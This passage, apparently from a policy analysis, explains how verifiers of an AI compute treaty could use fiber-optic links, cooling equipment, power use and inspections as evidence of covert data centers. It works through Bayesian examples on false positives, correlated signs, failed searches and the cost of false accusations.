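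Zayo says the 8,000 miles will contain more than 15 million miles of fiber, or about 1,900 strands (over 900 pairs) per route on average. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, the most demanding case considered so far, would need about 120 pairs. Zayo also says it will keep significant spare capacity on these routes for future customers. So high strand counts are becoming normal on long-haul routes, and where carriers build on this scale, even a petabit link might not need its own new cable.

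China builds far more cable. The annual bulletin of its industry ministry, 工业和信息化部's *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026), reports 2.113 million km of new cable lines in 2025, enough for more than 50,000 spurs of 40 km each. Nearly all of it was local. The long-haul total rose by 16,000 km, from 1.127 million km in 2024 (工业和信息化部, *2024年我国电信业务收入累计完成1.74万亿元*, 2025) to 1.143 million km in 2025. Zayo's figure of about 24,000 km over several years is not directly comparable, because it covers a single company and the Chinese figures, which are preliminary, cover the whole country.

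The pace of cable-laying also varies a lot from year to year. China laid 8.562 million km in 2024, four times as much as in 2025, so an analyst using an old figure could badly misjudge how many innocent spurs to expect.

China's official plan to 2030 now calls for direct fiber links between data centers and transmission at 400 Gbps or more to carry traffic for computing sites. Under the plan, the country's AI computing capacity is also expected to grow about sixfold, from 1,590 to 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). A private fiber between two Chinese data centers will therefore be weaker evidence of a violation in 2030 than it is today.

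### From 1,000 spurs to one building

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a country has 1,000 new spurs that an analyst can't explain, and 2 of them lead to covert sites. The chance that any one spur leads to a covert site is then 0.2%.

The analyst applies a test, such as whether the cable is much larger than the building's apparent business would need. The test flags half of the covert sites and 2% of the others:

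- Covert sites flagged: half of 2, or 1.
- Other sites flagged: 2% of 998, or about 20.

So the test flags about 21 spurs, one of which is real, and each flagged spur has about a 5% chance of being the real one. This usefully narrows the list from 1,000 to 21, but an accusation against the state based on one flagged spur would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

The calculation is easier to extend in odds:

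odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often covert sites show the sign ÷ how often other sites show it)

The odds that a site is covert start at 2 to 998, or about 1 to 500. The test is 25 times more likely to flag a covert site than another site (50% divided by 2%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 20. Suppose the analyst then finds unexplained power use at a flagged building, and this is 20 times more likely at a covert site. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to about 1 to 1, a chance of about one half.

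A good sign could plausibly be 20 times as likely at a covert data center as at an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters and would probably need large cooling equipment. If 60% of covert sites that size had a cooling tower, the ratio would be 20. A cooling tower would be of little use as a sign of a 1,000-chip site, because the chillers at such a site look ordinary.

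The result depends as much on the starting list as on the signs:

| Covert sites among the unexplained spurs | Chance after the test | Chance after the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 in 100 | 34% | 91% |

Chip records give some idea of how many covert sites there could be, although nobody can count them directly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of the frontier AI chips without a traced owner are attributed to China. At 5,000 chips per site, there would be about two covert sites if 1% of those chips were in them, and more than 200 if all of them were. Tracing more chips would therefore make every suspicious cable easier to interpret, even if it never led to a building.

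### Signs that share a cause

The step from 5% to one half is valid only if unexplained power use is just as rare among the flagged innocent buildings as among innocent buildings in general. That is often untrue. Data centers draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop. A telephone exchange also has a great deal of fiber, so its ordinary business explains both the suspicious link and the power use.

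Suppose that 60% of covert sites and 3% of innocent sites show constant power use, which gives the factor of 20. But 6 of the 20 innocent buildings that the test flagged are exchanges or private data centers, which also draw constant power, so the rate among flagged innocent buildings is 30%. Constant power use is then only twice as likely at a covert site as at a flagged innocent building, and it raises the chance that a flagged site is covert from 5% to about 9%. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 20 would have reported 50%.

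The error grows with each sign. Chillers, backup generators, a substation and a fence all come with an ordinary data center, so multiplying in a separate factor for each one could make a bank's data center look like a near-certain violation. An analyst should first use all these signs together to judge whether the building is a data center at all, then look for evidence that could distinguish a covert data center from a lawful one, such as a gap in a chip maker's delivery records or a false company name on the lease.

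Reports can share a cause too. Two informants who heard the same rumor provide little more evidence than one. In the Ladakh case, Indian officials said that foreign intelligence agencies agreed with their interpretation of the lines in the sand. If the agencies had looked at the same satellite images, their agreement was partly a second opinion on the same evidence.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", and a chip's security records and a staff interview are indeed very different sources. Such varied evidence strengthens a case more than another image of the same trench would.

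### How public trackers combine permits and images

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database that began with 13 large American sites. By late 2026 it covered 96 AI data centers, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's researchers measure chillers and cooling towers in sharp images to estimate how much power a site can use, then check the estimate against permits and company statements.

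Permits and estimates from cooling equipment each help with the other's weaknesses. Such an estimate can be off by a factor of two depending on fan speed, according to TechSpot, and a permit may narrow the range. But a permit describes what a company intends to build, and the result may be late or different. The Federation of American Scientists compared official announcements with satellite images of data centers in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone.

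This method would work less well against a covert site, which has no accurate permit to compare with the image. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI also expects to miss some obscure commercial sites that no news story or database mentions. Epoch AI's database doesn't treat network links as evidence either. It generally counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

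Trackers may be most useful to a verifier for clearing innocent sites. If trackers and permit files explained 900 of the 1,000 spurs in the example, and none of those 900 led to a covert site, the two covert sites would be among the remaining 100. A flagged spur would then have a 34% chance of leading to a covert site, instead of 5%. But a state could get its covert site onto the list of explained buildings by giving it a convincing commercial identity.

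Analysts can also use images to rule out a building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a large hall with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is likely a warehouse. This test works for the large data centers it studied but is less reliable for a small one inside a working warehouse.

### What it means to find no link

The less likely a search was to find a link, the less its failure should lower suspicion. Suppose other evidence gives a building a 50% chance of being a covert site. An analyst checks images, permits and any available carrier records for a link larger than the building's stated business would need, and finds none. The detection chances in the table below are again illustrative, and the table assumes that innocent buildings never have such a link.

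| If the building is covert, how it trains | Link it needs | Chance the search finds it | Suspicion afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Under 1 Gbps, or none | 2% | 49.5% |
| Low-communication group | A few to tens of Gbps | 15% | 46% |
| Synchronous group on existing fiber | One to a few fiber pairs | 40% | 38% |
| Synchronous group with a new petabit cable | About 120 pairs | 95% | 5% |

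The analyst should come close to clearing the building only in the last case, which involves sites so large that other signs would probably have exposed them first. Usually the analyst doesn't know which arrangement to expect. If the original 50% consisted of 20% for a self-contained site, 20% for a low-communication group and 10% for a synchronous group on existing fiber, the failed search would lower the total to 46%. The chance of a synchronous group would fall to 6.5%, and the chance of a self-contained site would rise slightly to 21%.

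A larger group of links should be easier to catch, because a verifier that finds one link can follow it to the others. If each of 20 links had an independent 10% chance of discovery, all 20 would escape only about 12% of the time. But the same state would have built all 20, probably in the same way, so if hanging fiber on power lines hides one link, it will probably hide the rest.

Missing signs can share a cause, just as positive ones can. A site in a mine with its own generator may show no chillers and draw no grid power, both as a result of one decision. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power even a site that large covertly. The analyst should not treat the missing chillers and the missing grid connection as two independent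 reasons to lower the estimate.

Satellite searches have a similar blind spot. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each would also be below 10 megawatts, so a search with this classifier could miss all of them.

Finding nothing across a whole country is somewhat more informative. Suppose an analyst thinks the 1,000 spurs are equally likely to include two covert sites or none, and investigators visit every flagged building and find nothing. If each site independently had a 50% chance of escaping the test, the test would miss both 25% of the time, so the probability that they exist falls from 50% to 20%.

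### What a false accusation costs

In 1993 the United States said a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States did not apologize, and Chinese officials were still citing the case decades later. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was meant for a secret nuclear plant. After months of negotiation, an American team entered the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

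A false accusation about a data center could do similar damage. The accused state might demand inspections in return or leave the agreement, and other parties would be slower to believe the next warning. Publishing the evidence also reveals what the verifier can detect, as when Cuba's engineers fixed their routing after reading Madory's post. An inspection can also expose lawful secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, and a military base with new fiber probably holds a lot of it.

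### What to do at each level of suspicion

A simple rule is to act when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost, which means when the chance of a covert site is above

cost of being wrong ÷ (cost of being wrong + value of being right)

If a mistaken inspection request would do a third as much harm as finding a covert site would do good, the threshold is 25%. If a mistaken public accusation would do four times as much harm as finding the site would do good, the threshold is 80%. These ratios are political judgments, and governments could reasonably disagree about them.

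Satellite images have a very low threshold. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price, one sharp image of the 3.1 square kilometers within 1 km of each of the 1,000 buildings would cost about $47,000 in all, before minimum orders, and nobody on the ground would notice. With the numbers from the example, the steps might look like this:

| What the analyst has | Chance | Reasonable next step |
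|---|---|---|
| An unexplained spur | 0.2% | Check permits, trackers and one sharp image |
| A spur that the test flagged | 5% | Order repeated images, and look for power and chip records |
| A flagged spur and one independent sign | 50% | Ask the state privately, or request an inspection |
| The same, with a false answer | Well above 50% | Request an inspection |
| Undeclared chips that inspectors have seen | Near 100% | Accuse the state openly |

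Asking the state privately is easier than an inspection and may produce a simple explanation, but it also warns the state. At eight chips to a server, a site with 5,000 chips has 625 servers, which could leave on a few trucks. The analyst should therefore order daily images before the verifier asks, because a convoy leaving the next night would be better evidence than the cable. The verifier could also ask about several buildings at once, so that the state can't tell which one prompted the question.

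How much a refusal to admit inspectors means depends on who refuses. Suppose 90% of covert sites would turn inspectors away, compared with 45% of innocent military bases and 5% of innocent warehouses. A refusal would then double the odds that a military base is a covert site, but multiply the odds for a warehouse by 18. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could avoid part of this problem by making refusal itself a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a lack of cooperation is already treated as a sign of a violation.

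Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Their own analysis ends when a violation is detected and does not cover the response. Existing treaties differ on how much evidence it takes to send inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its own council to vote in favor of an inspection.

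The test ban's rule would be much harder to satisfy with evidence about a cable. Baker and colleagues observe that outsiders struggle to check what national intelligence agencies report. A government may also be unwilling to show 30 others an intercepted signal or name an informant. A commercial image of a trench might persuade more governments than stronger evidence that they can't see.
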